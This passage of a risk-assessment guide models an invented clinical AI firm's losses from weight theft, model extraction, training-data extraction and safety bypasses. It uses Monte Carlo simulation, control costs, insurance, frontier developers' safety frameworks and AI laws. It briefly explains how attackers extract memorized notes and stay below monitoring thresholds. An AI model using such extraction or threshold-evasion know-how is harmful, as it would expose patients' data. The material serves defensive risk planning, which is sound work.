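The US figure is from Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026), the UK figure is from IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), and the two figures for AI attacks are from eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. Model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model's outputs, most closely matches the example firm's inference scenario.

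But the $6.07 million figure may be based on very few cases. Only about 120 of the organizations surveyed reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, and these breaches were of several kinds. Companies that can recognize a model inversion attack are also probably larger and better monitored than most, and larger companies tend to have more expensive breaches.

The survey also leaves out undetected breaches, which may include most thefts of weights. *Cost-of-Breach Disclosure* (2026), an unofficial summary of the previous edition, lists further limits. The sample favoured larger organizations, whose own representatives estimated the costs, and the average left out breaches of more than a million records. The estimates may also have missed long-term competitive damage, which is the main loss when a rival copies a model. If the 2026 edition has the same limits, its average is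 too high for many small companies and too low for the worst breaches.

An average can also be far from a typical case. If nine breaches cost $1 million each and the tenth costs $41 million, the average is $5 million, although no breach costs close to that.

IBM reports that organizations that used AI and automation extensively in security saved $1.93 million per breach. Well-run companies may be more likely both to buy such tools and to handle a breach cheaply, so the example firm can't assume the tools would save it the same amount.

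### The example firm's loss ranges

The firm builds each range by imagining two events, one so mild that only one in 20 would cost less and one so bad that only one in 20 would cost more, and adding up each event's costs. Adding the 95th percentiles for each form of loss instead would make the total too high, because such large losses would rarely all occur together.

The firm earns $20,000 a year from each hospital and expects a typical hospital to stay for three more years, so it loses $60,000 when one leaves. The figures below are in thousands of dollars, and all are invented.

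| Event | Investigation and repair | Notification | Fines and claims | Lost customers | Lost lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft, mild | 340 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 500 |
| Weight theft, bad | 1,500 | 500 | 2,200 | 2,400 | 1,400 | 8,000 |
| Extraction, mild | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180 | 250 |
| Extraction, bad | 350 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 3,150 | 4,000 |
| Training-data disclosure, mild | 400 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 0 | 1,000 |
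| Training-data disclosure, bad | 5,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 25,000 |
| Harmful bypass, mild | 15 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Harmful bypass, bad | 100 | 0 | 340 | 60 | 0 | 500 |

**Weight theft would cost the firm an estimated $0.5 million to $8 million.** In the mild case, nobody uses the stolen file, and most of the cost is the investigation. Five outside specialists working for 30 days at $2,000 a day each cost $300,000, and replacing passwords and keys costs another $40,000. In the bad case, the criminals publish the weights, 40 hospitals leave and others demand compensation. A competitor uses the model, so the probability in the lost-lead formula becomes 1. The firm assumes that it won't pay a ransom, because it could never confirm that the criminals had deleted every copy.

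**Model extraction** would cost the firm an estimated $250,000 to $4 million. The lost lead accounts for most of the cost in both the mild and the bad case. The scenario already assumes that a competitor has won some of the firm's hospitals, so the firm counts them directly instead of using the formula. Three hospitals change suppliers in the mild case and 30 in the bad one. In the bad case, the firm also cuts its price by $5,000 for one year for each of the 270 remaining hospitals, which costs $1.35 million. The $500,000 for claims is the cost of suing the competitor.

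**The estimated loss from training-data disclosure is $1 million to $25 million**, depending mainly on how many patients the firm has to treat as affected. In the mild case, the firm can trace the leak to one group of hospitals and notifies 20,000 people at $5 each. In the bad case, it can't tell whose notes have leaked, so it notifies all 400,000 patients, and fines and claims average $30 per patient. It also has to take the model out of service and repeat part of the fine-tuning without the leaked notes, so some of the development cost becomes a loss in this case. The survey average for model inversion falls well inside the range.

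The firm makes $6 million a year in profit from 300 hospitals, so a $25 million loss would equal more than four years of that profit. If the firm went bankrupt, hospitals and patients would bear the cost of any claims it couldn't pay.

A **harmful bypass** would cost the firm an estimated **$20,000 to $500,000**. The annual rate counts only bypasses that harm a patient, and most of that harm is minor, such as an extra night under observation. The upper end depends on the patient's claim. The firm assumes that the hospital's insurer would pay most of the claim, because hospital staff acted on the answer. A death could cost much more than $500,000, but the firm expects this in fewer than one in 20 harmful bypasses.

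The firm should avoid counting the same loss twice. A hospital can leave only once, so the firm enters it under lost customers if it leaves out of distrust and under lost lead if a competitor wins it with a copied model. In the bad weight theft, eight months of lost lead at $200,000 a month would come to $1.6 million. But the firm has already counted the lost profit from the 40 of its 300 hospitals that left, so it reduces the figure to about $1.4 million. Survey averages usually include lost business too, so the firm compares its totals with them instead of adding them in.

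Courts also have to avoid counting the same loss twice. TriZetto accepted that it couldn't claim both its own lost profits and Syntel's avoided costs. In the Tata case, the Fifth Circuit warned about awarding damages for future use of a secret when an injunction already forbids that use. Faegre Drinker's *Fifth Circuit Provides Guidance on Damages and Injunctive Relief Under the DTSA* (2025) describes this kind of duplicative recovery.

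A theft can also lead to a second loss, because someone who steals the weights might extract patients' notes from them. The firm's rate for inference attacks covers only attempts through its API, so the firm counts this loss as part of the theft. It thinks fewer than one theft in 20 would result in this loss, so it places the cost among the outcomes above $8 million.

An assessor can also count compensation twice when the firm reports harm to outsiders in dollars. If a patient suffers $50,000 of harm and the firm pays the patient $30,000, the firm loses $30,000 and the patient still bears $20,000. The total loss is $50,000, but adding the firm's payment to the patient's original harm would give $80,000.

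## Combining the estimates and comparing controls

The example firm now has an annual rate and a range of loss for each of its four threats. It combines them using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random values for the uncertain quantities many times and records each result. FAIR also uses a form of this method, according to Wang, Neil and Fenton.

### Simulating a year

The firm simulates 100,000 versions of 2027, using the steps that Del Moral, Peters and Vergé (2012), in *An introduction to stochastic particle integration methods*, set out for insurers. In each version, the computer first draws the number of events of each kind from a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that happen at a steady rate. At a rate r,

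probability of n events in a year = e^(−r) × r^n ÷ n!

At a rate of 0.5, this gives a 61% chance of no harmful bypasses, 30% of one, 8% of two and about 1% of more than two.

To draw from this distribution, the computer multiplies random numbers between 0 and 1 until the product is no greater than e^(−r), which is 0.607 here. The number of events is one less than the number of random numbers used. If the first number is 0.8, the computer continues. If the second is 0.6, the product is 0.48, so it stops and records one bypass. Del Moral and colleagues leave out the subtraction in their printed algorithm, so anyone who copied it exactly would count one extra event of each kind every year.

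Next, the computer draws a loss for each event from a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve on which most losses are moderate and a few are very large. The logarithm of the loss follows a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The firm gets both from its low figure L (the 5th percentile) and its high figure H (the 95th):

μ = (ln L + ln H) ÷ 2

σ = (ln H − ln L) ÷ 3.29

The 5th and 95th percentiles of a normal curve are 3.29 standard deviations apart. The median loss is e^μ, and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2). For weight theft, in millions of dollars, L is 0.5 and H is 8. That makes μ 0.693 and σ 0.843, so the median loss is $2 million and the mean is $2.85 million. To draw one loss, the computer takes a random value z from the standard normal curve and calculates e^(μ + σz). It then adds up the year's losses and starts the next year.

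*MAGIC* (Battaglioni, Rafaiani and colleagues, 2022) describes a simpler method by Hubbard and Seiersen, in which each threat happens at most once a year. This works for thefts, which would hardly ever happen twice in a year. For harmful bypasses, it would give an average of 0.39 events a year instead of 0.5, underestimating the expected annual loss by about a fifth.

There is some evidence for both the Poisson and the lognormal. *Cyber Risk Assessment for Capital Management* (2022) fitted them to one industry's cyber incidents from 1997 to 2017. The Poisson fitted the yearly counts better than the negative binomial, which allows for more clustering, but 21 yearly counts are too few to rule out clusters. The lognormal fitted the losses better than two alternatives. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that a lognormal was an acceptable fit for every type of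 cyber loss except unauthorized contact or disclosure involving private information. That type is the closest to the firm's training-data disclosures, which account for more than half of its expected loss.

### The combined result

| Threat | Annual rate | Median loss | Mean loss | Expected annual loss | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | 0.02 | $2 million | $2.85 million | $57,000 | 13% |
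| Model extraction | 0.05 | $1 million | $1.43 million | $71,000 | 16% |
| Training-data disclosure | 0.03 | $5 million | $8.07 million | $242,000 | 54% |
| Harmful bypass | 0.5 | $100,000 | $160,000 | $81,000 | 18% |
| Total | 0.6 | | | $451,000 | |

Harmful bypasses make up five in six of the events the firm should expect, but less than a fifth of the expected loss. Over half of the expected loss comes from disclosures, though they are only one event in 20.

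The firm can calculate these averages without a simulation, so they are a good check on the program. With a total rate of 0.6 events a year, the chance of at least one event in a year is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%. If the program's result is very different, the program contains a mistake.

Large losses need one more step. Del Moral and colleagues show that for a heavy-tailed distribution such as the lognormal, the chance that a year's losses exceed a very large amount is close to the annual rate multiplied by the chance that a single loss exceeds it. About 14% of thefts would cost more than $5 million, as would 2.8% of extractions, half of all disclosures and almost no bypasses:

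0.02 × 0.14 + 0.05 × 0.028 + 0.03 × 0.5 ≈ 0.019

So the chance of a single loss above $5 million is about 1.9% a year. The simulation should show about a 2% chance that a year's losses total more than $5 million, because smaller losses occasionally add up to that much.

The program's precision depends on how many years it simulates. A run of 100,000 years should produce about 2,000 thefts and 3,000 disclosures, and its average annual loss should be within about $15,000 of the true mean 95% of the time. With 1,000 years, the margin would be about $150,000. Del Moral and colleagues used a million years for an example with three events a year, and warn that rarer events need many more. The firm therefore calculates the chances of its largest losses by hand.

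The inputs still need to be checked against outside data. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which draws on publicly reported incidents, puts a typical organization's chance of at least one significant security incident at 9.3% a year. The firm's rates for theft, extraction and disclosure imply a 9.5% chance from those three threats alone. In Cyentia's data, the 95th percentile of losses for companies with less than $100 million in revenue was $9.1 million, while the firm's figure for a disclosure is $25 million. The firm's estimates therefore look high. The firm can argue that most model thefts would never become public, that Cyentia's losses are mainly direct costs, and that few companies of its size hold 400,000 patients' notes. A reviewer should still ask about both the 9.5% chance and the $25 million loss.

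### Comparing two controls

The firm is considering two controls, and the figures for them are again invented. The first is to remove names, addresses and record numbers from the clinical notes and retrain the model on what is left. The firm expects this to prevent 70% of disclosures rather than all of them, because a rare diagnosis and a date can identify a patient without a name. The second is hardware protection that keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside the processor that runs the model. An intruder with an administrator's password could then copy the weights file but not read it. The firm expects this to prevent 75% of thefts.

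| | Removing identifiers and retraining | Hardware protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $120,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected annual loss prevented | $169,000 | $43,000 |
| Net result per year | $49,000 gain | $57,000 cost |
| Loss prevented per dollar spent | $1.41 | $0.43 |
| Chance of a single loss above $5 million (now 1.9%) | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Annual rate at which the control pays for itself | 0.021 disclosures | 0.047 thefts |

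Removing identifiers is a better purchase than hardware protection because it prevents about four times as much loss for an extra $20,000 a year. It also more than halves the chance of a loss above $5 million, which hardware protection hardly changes.

Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, rank repairs to software flaws in the same way, by the risk each removes per unit of cost. To test whether uncertainty about how well controls work would change the ranking, they repeated it 1,000 times with different plausible values for the controls' effectiveness. The top five repairs stayed the same as long as there was moderate evidence about each control. Only repairs in the middle of the list, which had similar benefits, changed places.

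The firm's choice is similarly robust. Even if hardware protection stopped every theft, it would cost $100,000 and prevent only $57,000 of losses a year. Removing identifiers would still pay for itself if it prevented only half of all disclosures.

Controls can also overlap. The firm worked out earlier that limiting traffic from its storage could cut the theft rate from 0.02 to 0.005, or to 0.0125 if thieves compressed the file first. If it set that limit first and hardware protection still stopped three-quarters of the remaining thefts, the hardware would prevent only $11,000 to $27,000 of losses a year. Shaffer and Voicu combine controls by multiplying the shares of attacks that get past each one, which assumes that the controls work independently. But an intruder with administrator rights might get past several at once, so multiplying could overstate the combined protection.

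### Sensitivity and the value of better information

Sensitivity analysis shows which uncertain inputs matter. The simplest version changes one input at a time, from the low end to the high end of its range, and keeps the others at their best guesses.

| Rate that changes | Range | Total expected annual loss at the low end | At the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | 0.005 to 0.08 | $408,000 | $622,000 |
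| Model extraction | 0.017 to 0.15 | $404,000 | $594,000 |
| Training-data disclosure | 0.006 to 0.14 | $257,000 | $1,339,000 |
| Harmful bypass | 0.15 to 1.7 | $395,000 | $645,000 |

The disclosure rate has by far the largest effect on the total. In other analyses, no single factor may dominate. Murray and colleagues used nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks to measure how much the whole distribution of risk changed when they fixed one of four factors, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. All four contributed about equally, so better data on any one of them would have left most of the uncertainty in place.

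A large effect on the total doesn't necessarily mean a large effect on a decision. Hardware protection pays for itself only if the theft rate is above

$100,000 ÷ (0.75 × $2.85 million) ≈ 0.047

This is more than twice the firm's best guess but well inside its range of 0.005 to 0.08. At the top of the range, hardware protection would prevent $171,000 of losses a year and be worth buying. Knowing the exact extraction rate would not help the firm decide whether to buy it.

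The firm should also check whether its best guess is a mean or a median. The calculation so far uses 0.02 as the mean rate. If 0.02 is instead the median of a lognormal distribution with 90% of its probability between 0.005 and 0.08, the mean rate is 0.029, because the high values raise it. Hardware protection would then prevent about $61,000 of losses a year, which is still less than its cost.

Better information about the theft rate is worth paying for only if it might change the decision. Suppose the firm thinks there is an 80% chance that the true rate is 0.01 and a 20% chance that it is 0.06, which keeps the mean at 0.02. Without further information, it doesn't buy the hardware. If it learned that the rate was 0.06, it would buy, and gain $28,000 a year after paying for the control. If it learned that the rate was 0.01, it would do what it had planned anyway. So the most it should pay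 to learn the true rate is

0.2 × $28,000 ≈ $5,700 for each year that it would use the answer

A real investigation would leave some doubt, so it would be worth less. If the firm used the answer for three years, a $20,000 test of how easily an intruder could reach the weights would cost more than it was worth for this decision, though it might find flaws worth fixing.

The same calculation gives a much larger figure for the other control, removing the identifiers, which the firm currently plans to do. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the disclosure rate is 0.01 and a 25% chance that it is 0.09, which keeps the mean at 0.03. At a rate of 0.01, removing the identifiers would cost $120,000 a year and prevent only $56,000 of losses. Learning the true rate would therefore have a 75% chance of saving the firm about $64,000 a year, which makes the information worth about $48,000 a year. The firm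 should spend its research money on disclosures first, even though it already plans to buy that control. A larger test with planted notes would provide part of this information, but it couldn't show how many people will attempt an attack.

### When one attack leads to another

So far, the simulation has drawn each threat independently, but an intruder who steals the weights may also take the fine-tuning notes. Suppose that, of the 0.03 disclosures expected each year, 0.01 happened in the same intrusion as a theft. The expected annual loss would stay at $451,000, because the firm would suffer the same number of thefts and disclosures. But some incidents would combine both losses, so the chance of a single incident costing more than $10 million would rise from about 0.8% to 0.9% a year. The increase is small because disclosures alone cause most losses of that size.

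Stolen weights create a more serious link, because the thief can attack the model offline for as long as they like. The firm's disclosure rate is based on an attacker who can request about 27,000 letters before somebody notices. If the chance of reproducing a particular note in one sample is one in a million, that attacker has a 2.7% chance of getting it. A thief who runs the model on their own machines can take 3 million samples, which gives a 95% chance, and the firm will have no log of the attempts. For membership inference, the thief can also compare the model's internal probabilities with those of the public base model.

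This link raises the expected loss as well as the chance of an extreme one. The firm assumed that fewer than one theft in 20 would lead to a disclosure, which would add at most about $8,000 a year to the expected loss. If half of all thefts did, the mean cost of a theft would rise from $2.85 million to about $6.9 million. Hardware protection would then prevent about $103,000 of losses a year and just pay for itself. The true saving would be a little lower, since one investigation would cover both the theft and the disclosure. Whether hardware protection is worth buying therefore depends on both how often thieves steal the weights and what they do with them.

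If the firm removes the identifiers first, stolen weights will reveal much less about patients. The $169,000 doesn't include this benefit, so the table understates the value of removing identifiers and would overstate the value of adding hardware protection afterwards.

Events of the same kind can also cluster. Shaffer and Voicu give the example of hundreds of machines behind one vulnerable gateway. The expected number of break-ins is the same as for independent machines, but the break-ins tend to happen together. A bypass that nurses share could have the same effect. Instead of one harmful bypass every two years, the firm might have ten in one year and none for the next 19. The average would still be 0.5 bypasses and $81,000 a year, but the bad year would cost $1.6 million.

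Errors in the estimates can be linked too. Suppose one expert expects 0.01 thefts a year at $1 million each, and another expects 0.05 at $5 million each. Their expected annual losses are $10,000 and $250,000, which average $130,000. If the firm averaged the rates and losses separately, then multiplied them, it would get 0.03 × $3 million, or $90,000. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by taking all the values in each simulated draw from the same expert.

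### Rare, very large losses

The firm loses nothing in 55% of the simulated years, but each year it has a 1.5% chance of a single loss larger than the $6 million it earns annually from its hospitals. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such loss is about 14%. The average annual loss of $451,000 does not show this spread, and the firm will probably never have a year that costs that amount. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. A loss exceedance curve plots this probability for a range of amounts, and the table gives four points from the firm's curve.

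| Size of a single loss | Chance of at least one in a year | Share of such losses due to disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Above $1 million | 7.1% | 38% |
| Above $5 million | 1.9% | 78% |
| Above $10 million | 0.8% | 91% |
| Above $25 million | 0.15% | 98% |

Real losses are even more uneven than the firm's. For incidents from 2015 to 2024, Cyentia Institute found a median loss of $603,000, a 95th percentile of $32 million and a mean of $14 million. The mean is about 23 times the median, so a budget set at the mean would be far more than a typical incident requires but would still fall far short of covering the worst. Cyentia Institute's *exaggeration per record* recommends reporting at least the median and a high percentile.

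The bottom row of the firm's table is the least reliable. Shaffer and Voicu warn that a lognormal captures the skew of cyber losses but understates the most extreme ones. Cyentia's figures are consistent with this, since a lognormal with the same median and 95th percentile would have a mean of about $11 million, roughly a fifth too low. The FAIR Institute's *How to Factor Worst-Case Cyber Events into Risk Analysis* describes a study of the 100 largest cyber losses over five years, in which the median loss was $47 million and five losses reached $1 billion or more.

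The firm can test how much this matters by replacing the top of the disclosure curve with a heavier tail. Above $25 million, it uses a Pareto distribution, in which doubling the loss reduces the chance of exceeding it by about 65%, however large the loss already is. The 5th and 95th percentiles stay the same, so the firm can't tell from its estimates which curve is right.

| | Lognormal | Pareto above $25 million |
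|---|---|---|
| Share of disclosures that cost more than $100 million | 0.11% | 0.63% |
| Expected annual loss from disclosures | $242,000 | $293,000 |

The heavier tail makes a loss above $100 million nearly six times as likely but raises the expected annual loss by only about a fifth, so someone who compared only the averages would barely notice the difference.

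## Risk acceptance, legal duties and review

The example firm estimates a 3% chance each year that someone will extract a patient's diagnosis from its model. Someone with authority must decide whether that risk is tolerable, and the firm must be able to show later who made the decision, what evidence it was based on and how long it applies.

### Setting a tolerance

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* lists four responses to a risk: mitigating (reducing), transferring, avoiding or accepting it. The firm would reduce its disclosure risk by removing identifiers from the notes, and transfer part of the cost by buying insurance. It would avoid a risk by cancelling a plan to train a model on notes from HIV clinics. It accepts whatever risk it knowingly leaves in place, so most decisions combine acceptance with another response.

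A tolerance is the most risk an organization is willing to bear. The board should set it before seeing the estimates, because otherwise people tend to pick a limit that the current result satisfies. The example firm's board set two limits for 2027 (both invented):

- The chance of a single loss above $5 million must not exceed 1% a year.
- The chance that anyone extracts a real patient's diagnosis through the API must not exceed 1% a year.

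The firm currently exceeds both limits, at 1.9% and 3%. Removing identifiers would reduce both figures to about 0.9%. The board added the second limit because a firm could meet a financial limit by buying insurance, which does not help the patients.

The margin is small. If removing identifiers prevents 70% of disclosures, the plausible range for their rate falls from 0.006–0.14 to about 0.002–0.04 a year, and most of the new range is above the limit. A tolerance should therefore specify whether it applies to the best guess or to the top of the range. The board applies it to the best guess, but lets each acceptance last only until the next test.

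### The register entry

A risk register lists an organization's risks and what the organization has decided about each. This is the firm's entry for training-data disclosure. The name, dates and figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Someone with a hospital employee's login gets the model to output notes it memorized in fine-tuning, and patients' diagnoses become known |
| Owner | Ines Marek, head of product |
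| Annual rate now | 0.03 (plausible range 0.006 to 0.14) |
| Loss per event | $1 million to $25 million, mean $8.07 million |
| Expected annual loss now | $242,000 |
| Patients the firm may have to notify | 20,000 to 400,000 |
| Decision | Reduce: remove identifiers and retrain by March 31, 2027, at $120,000 a year. Transfer: ask the insurer for written confirmation of cover. Accept the rest |
| Expected after treatment | Annual rate 0.009, expected annual loss $73,000 |
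| Weakest evidence | Number of attempts per year |
| Approved | By the board, December 15, 2026 |
| Acceptance expires | June 30, 2027, after a new test with planted notes |
| Reopen sooner if | The API returns probabilities, the firm adds new notes, a supplier reports a breach, or anyone recovers a planted note |

The risk owner has to be able to spend money and take the model out of service, because a security engineer who can do neither could only report that the risk remains.

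The risk exceeds both limits until the firm finishes retraining, so the board also has to approve a temporary exception. The firm can make the exception safer by lowering the threshold for investigating an account from 1,000 letters a day to 300. An attacker who stayed below the threshold would then get about 9,000 samples a month instead of 27,000. For a passage with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each sample, the chance of extraction would fall from 93% to 59%. However, the lower threshold would require staff to phone more of the large hospitals.

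### What insurance covers

Cyber insurance developed in response to network intrusions and data breaches. Policies usually pay for investigators, notification, legal defence and claims from people whose data leaked. They usually exclude bodily injury and the value of stolen trade secrets.

These exclusions affect the firm's four scenarios differently. After a weight theft, the policy would probably pay for the investigation but not the lost lead over competitors. It might pay nothing for model extraction, because a competitor with a valid account hasn't broken into anything. Training-data disclosure fits the policy best, though an insurer could dispute whether a model's answer to an authorized user counts as a breach. A patient's injury after a bypass falls under liability insurance, where some insurers have been withdrawing cover. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced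 optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Other insurers have done the opposite, such as the cyber insurer Coalition, which in 2024 added wording that expressly covers security failures caused by AI.

Because wording varies so much, the firm should send its insurer the four scenarios and ask for a written answer on each. It should ask again at every renewal.

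Suppose the insurer confirms cover for disclosures, with a $250,000 deductible and a $10 million limit. If about three-quarters of each loss is eligible for cover, the average payment would be about $4.5 million per loss. At the rate expected after retraining, payments would average about $40,000 a year. The firm might reasonably pay a premium of $60,000, because the policy would lower the annual chance of an uninsured loss above $5 million from 0.9% to 0.5%. But in the $25 million case, the firm would still have to pay $15 million itself, equal to two and a half years of its profit from hospitals.

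### Capability triggers at frontier developers

Frontier developers mostly decide how well to protect a model based on what it can do. Anthropic calls this an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model exceeds a certain capability level, the developer introduces stricter safeguards, including ones against theft of the weights.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the most explicit about security. Version 3.1, from April, matches each capability to a security level based on RAND's five. Level 2+ is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

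| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with modest resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Greatly assist high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ | States may want it, but defenders can adapt, so the cost of more security is probably not justified |
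| Change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale (exploratory) | 2+ | The harm is slower, and society can defend itself |
| Substantially accelerate AI development | 3 | A thief could progress to more powerful models, though the weights alone give only part of the benefit |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could quickly build far more capable models |

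Google adopts RAND's goals for each level, without committing to RAND's specific measures.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate research. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. For models that reach the weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 protections. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

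Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the 2025 version didn't specify the response to Critical capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, it designated Astra its first Critical model, for cybersecurity. A threshold is much less useful if the developer has to work out the response when a model is already close to it.

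The main argument for capability triggers is that a developer can test what a model can do, but can't observe how often states try to steal one. When an estimate of harm could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, someone who wants to avoid an expensive control can easily find a probability low enough to justify doing without it. A trigger makes that harder and requires action before any loss occurs. OpenAI also applies a margin of safety. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, says the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had.

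Critics can answer that triggers still depend on a probability estimate but leave it unstated. Google's choice of level 2+ for weapons-related models depends on a judgement about who is likely to steal them, but Google gives no figure that an outsider could dispute. The tests can also be inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out one of its research thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

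Exceptions weaken triggers further. Google may accept a lower security level for a model that is at least as well protected as similar models elsewhere. This makes sense for one company, since stealing its model adds little harm if an equivalent is easier to steal, but it could leave every company equally exposed. Google acknowledges that its recommendations work only if the whole field follows them. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI has proposed that leading developers share thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one.

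Capability triggers also don't account for what a model has memorized. The example firm's model would reach none of Google's thresholds, yet its theft could expose the data of 400,000 patients, so the firm needs its two numerical limits. A frontier developer has more reason to use a trigger to set minimum security, but it still needs estimates to decide how much to spend above that minimum.

Developers already mix the two approaches. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates some dangers from misaligned models in words, such as "very unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

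### What the law requires

Voluntary policies may not be enough to secure frontier models, because companies face competitive pressure and take different approaches. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care, and identifies four elements that matter: capable leadership, security requirements, checks on compliance and means of enforcement. Of these, the new AI laws are strongest on security requirements.

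| Law | Main duties relevant to the four threats | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems need cybersecurity suited to their risks, including measures against evasion and attacks on confidentiality where appropriate | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
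| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers must publish a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, and frontier developers must report critical safety incidents | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |

The high-risk dates are the postponed ones set by the EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The RAISE Act date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

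Violations of Articles 15 and 55 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although for Article 15 smaller companies face the lower of the two. California can impose fines of up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Several of these laws require an assessment, but the EU, California and New York laws don't prescribe a way to calculate likelihood. Article 15 requires protection, while Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to estimate and evaluate its risks. Article 55 requires model testing to follow standardized protocols, but such tests measure the model's behavior and can't establish how often someone will attack it.

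The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign to help show they comply with Article 55, comes closest to setting out a method for estimating risk. Signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm, but can choose whether to express the result as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. For security, they state which attackers they intend to stop, then protect unreleased weights, restrict access to them, guard against insiders and test the defences. They have five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which someone copies the weights. OpenAI organizes the security section of its Frontier Governance Framework in much the same way, and uses the framework to meet both the Code and SB 53.

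SB 53 will add only limited data on weight thefts. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft, counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so the state may never hear about a theft that harms nobody.

Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits, a form of the compliance checks that Mitch and colleagues consider essential. An audit can establish whether a developer followed its own framework, but if that framework contains no annual rates, the developer could pass without ever having estimated one. Developers should check the final text for the audits' scope and starting date.

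None of the frontier laws applies to the example firm because its model is far too small. Article 15 would apply if the firm sold to European hospitals and its software counted as a medical device that needs outside certification. As a US company that handles hospital records, the firm must already assess risks to electronic patient data accurately and thoroughly under the HIPAA Security Rule. That rule also lets the firm choose its method. The register entry and the calculations behind it would be useful evidence that the firm had done the assessment.

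### Metrics and reasons to reopen the assessment

In action MS-2.7-004, Autio and colleagues ask organizations to identify metrics of how well their security measures work. Their examples include unauthorized access attempts, inference, bypass, extraction and successful penetrations. A count alone is hard to interpret, because a rise could mean more attackers or better detection. The firm therefore compares each count with the number it expects.

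| What the firm counts | Expected per year | Reopen the estimate at |
|---|---|---|
| Serious intrusions into its cloud systems | 0.4 | 2 |
| Intrusions that reach the weights | 0.1 | 1 |
| Sustained attempts to copy the model | 0.1 | 1 |
| Sustained attempts to extract patients' notes | 0.3 | 2 |
| Persistent bypass attempts found in the logs | 8 | 14 |

If the estimates are right, each of these thresholds has less than a 10% chance of being reached in a given year. With five thresholds, the firm should still expect an unnecessary review every three or four years. For bypass attempts, the firm uses eight rather than its full estimate of ten because its log search misses some.

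The firm should redo the assessment after some events, regardless of the counts. If a new interface returned probabilities, the firm would have to repeat its membership-inference test before launch. After a breach at a supplier, it would replace any keys the supplier held and re-estimate the theft rate. If a free model became able to break into networks like the firm's, a criminal group could succeed more often at every step of stealing the weights.

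Frontier developers have similar rules. OpenAI considers updating its report on a model when further training changes the model's abilities, when new uses increase the risk or after a serious incident. It also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and must analyse a much riskier internal model within 30 days of identifying it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence of Astra's abilities as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI has since required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

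### Scoring past forecasts

At each review, the firm should check its old forecasts against what happened. The Brier score is a common way to do this:

score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. If the firm forecasts a 2% chance of weight theft, it scores 0.0004 if no theft occurs and 0.96 if one does.

Rare events give the firm little evidence for scoring its forecasts. Suppose one employee puts the chance of theft at 2% a year and another at 8%. The chance of ten years without a theft would be 82% if the first were right and 43% if the second were, so a decade without one would favour the first estimate by less than two to one. Somebody who forecast zero every year would have a perfect score until the first theft, and would keep it if that theft went undetected.

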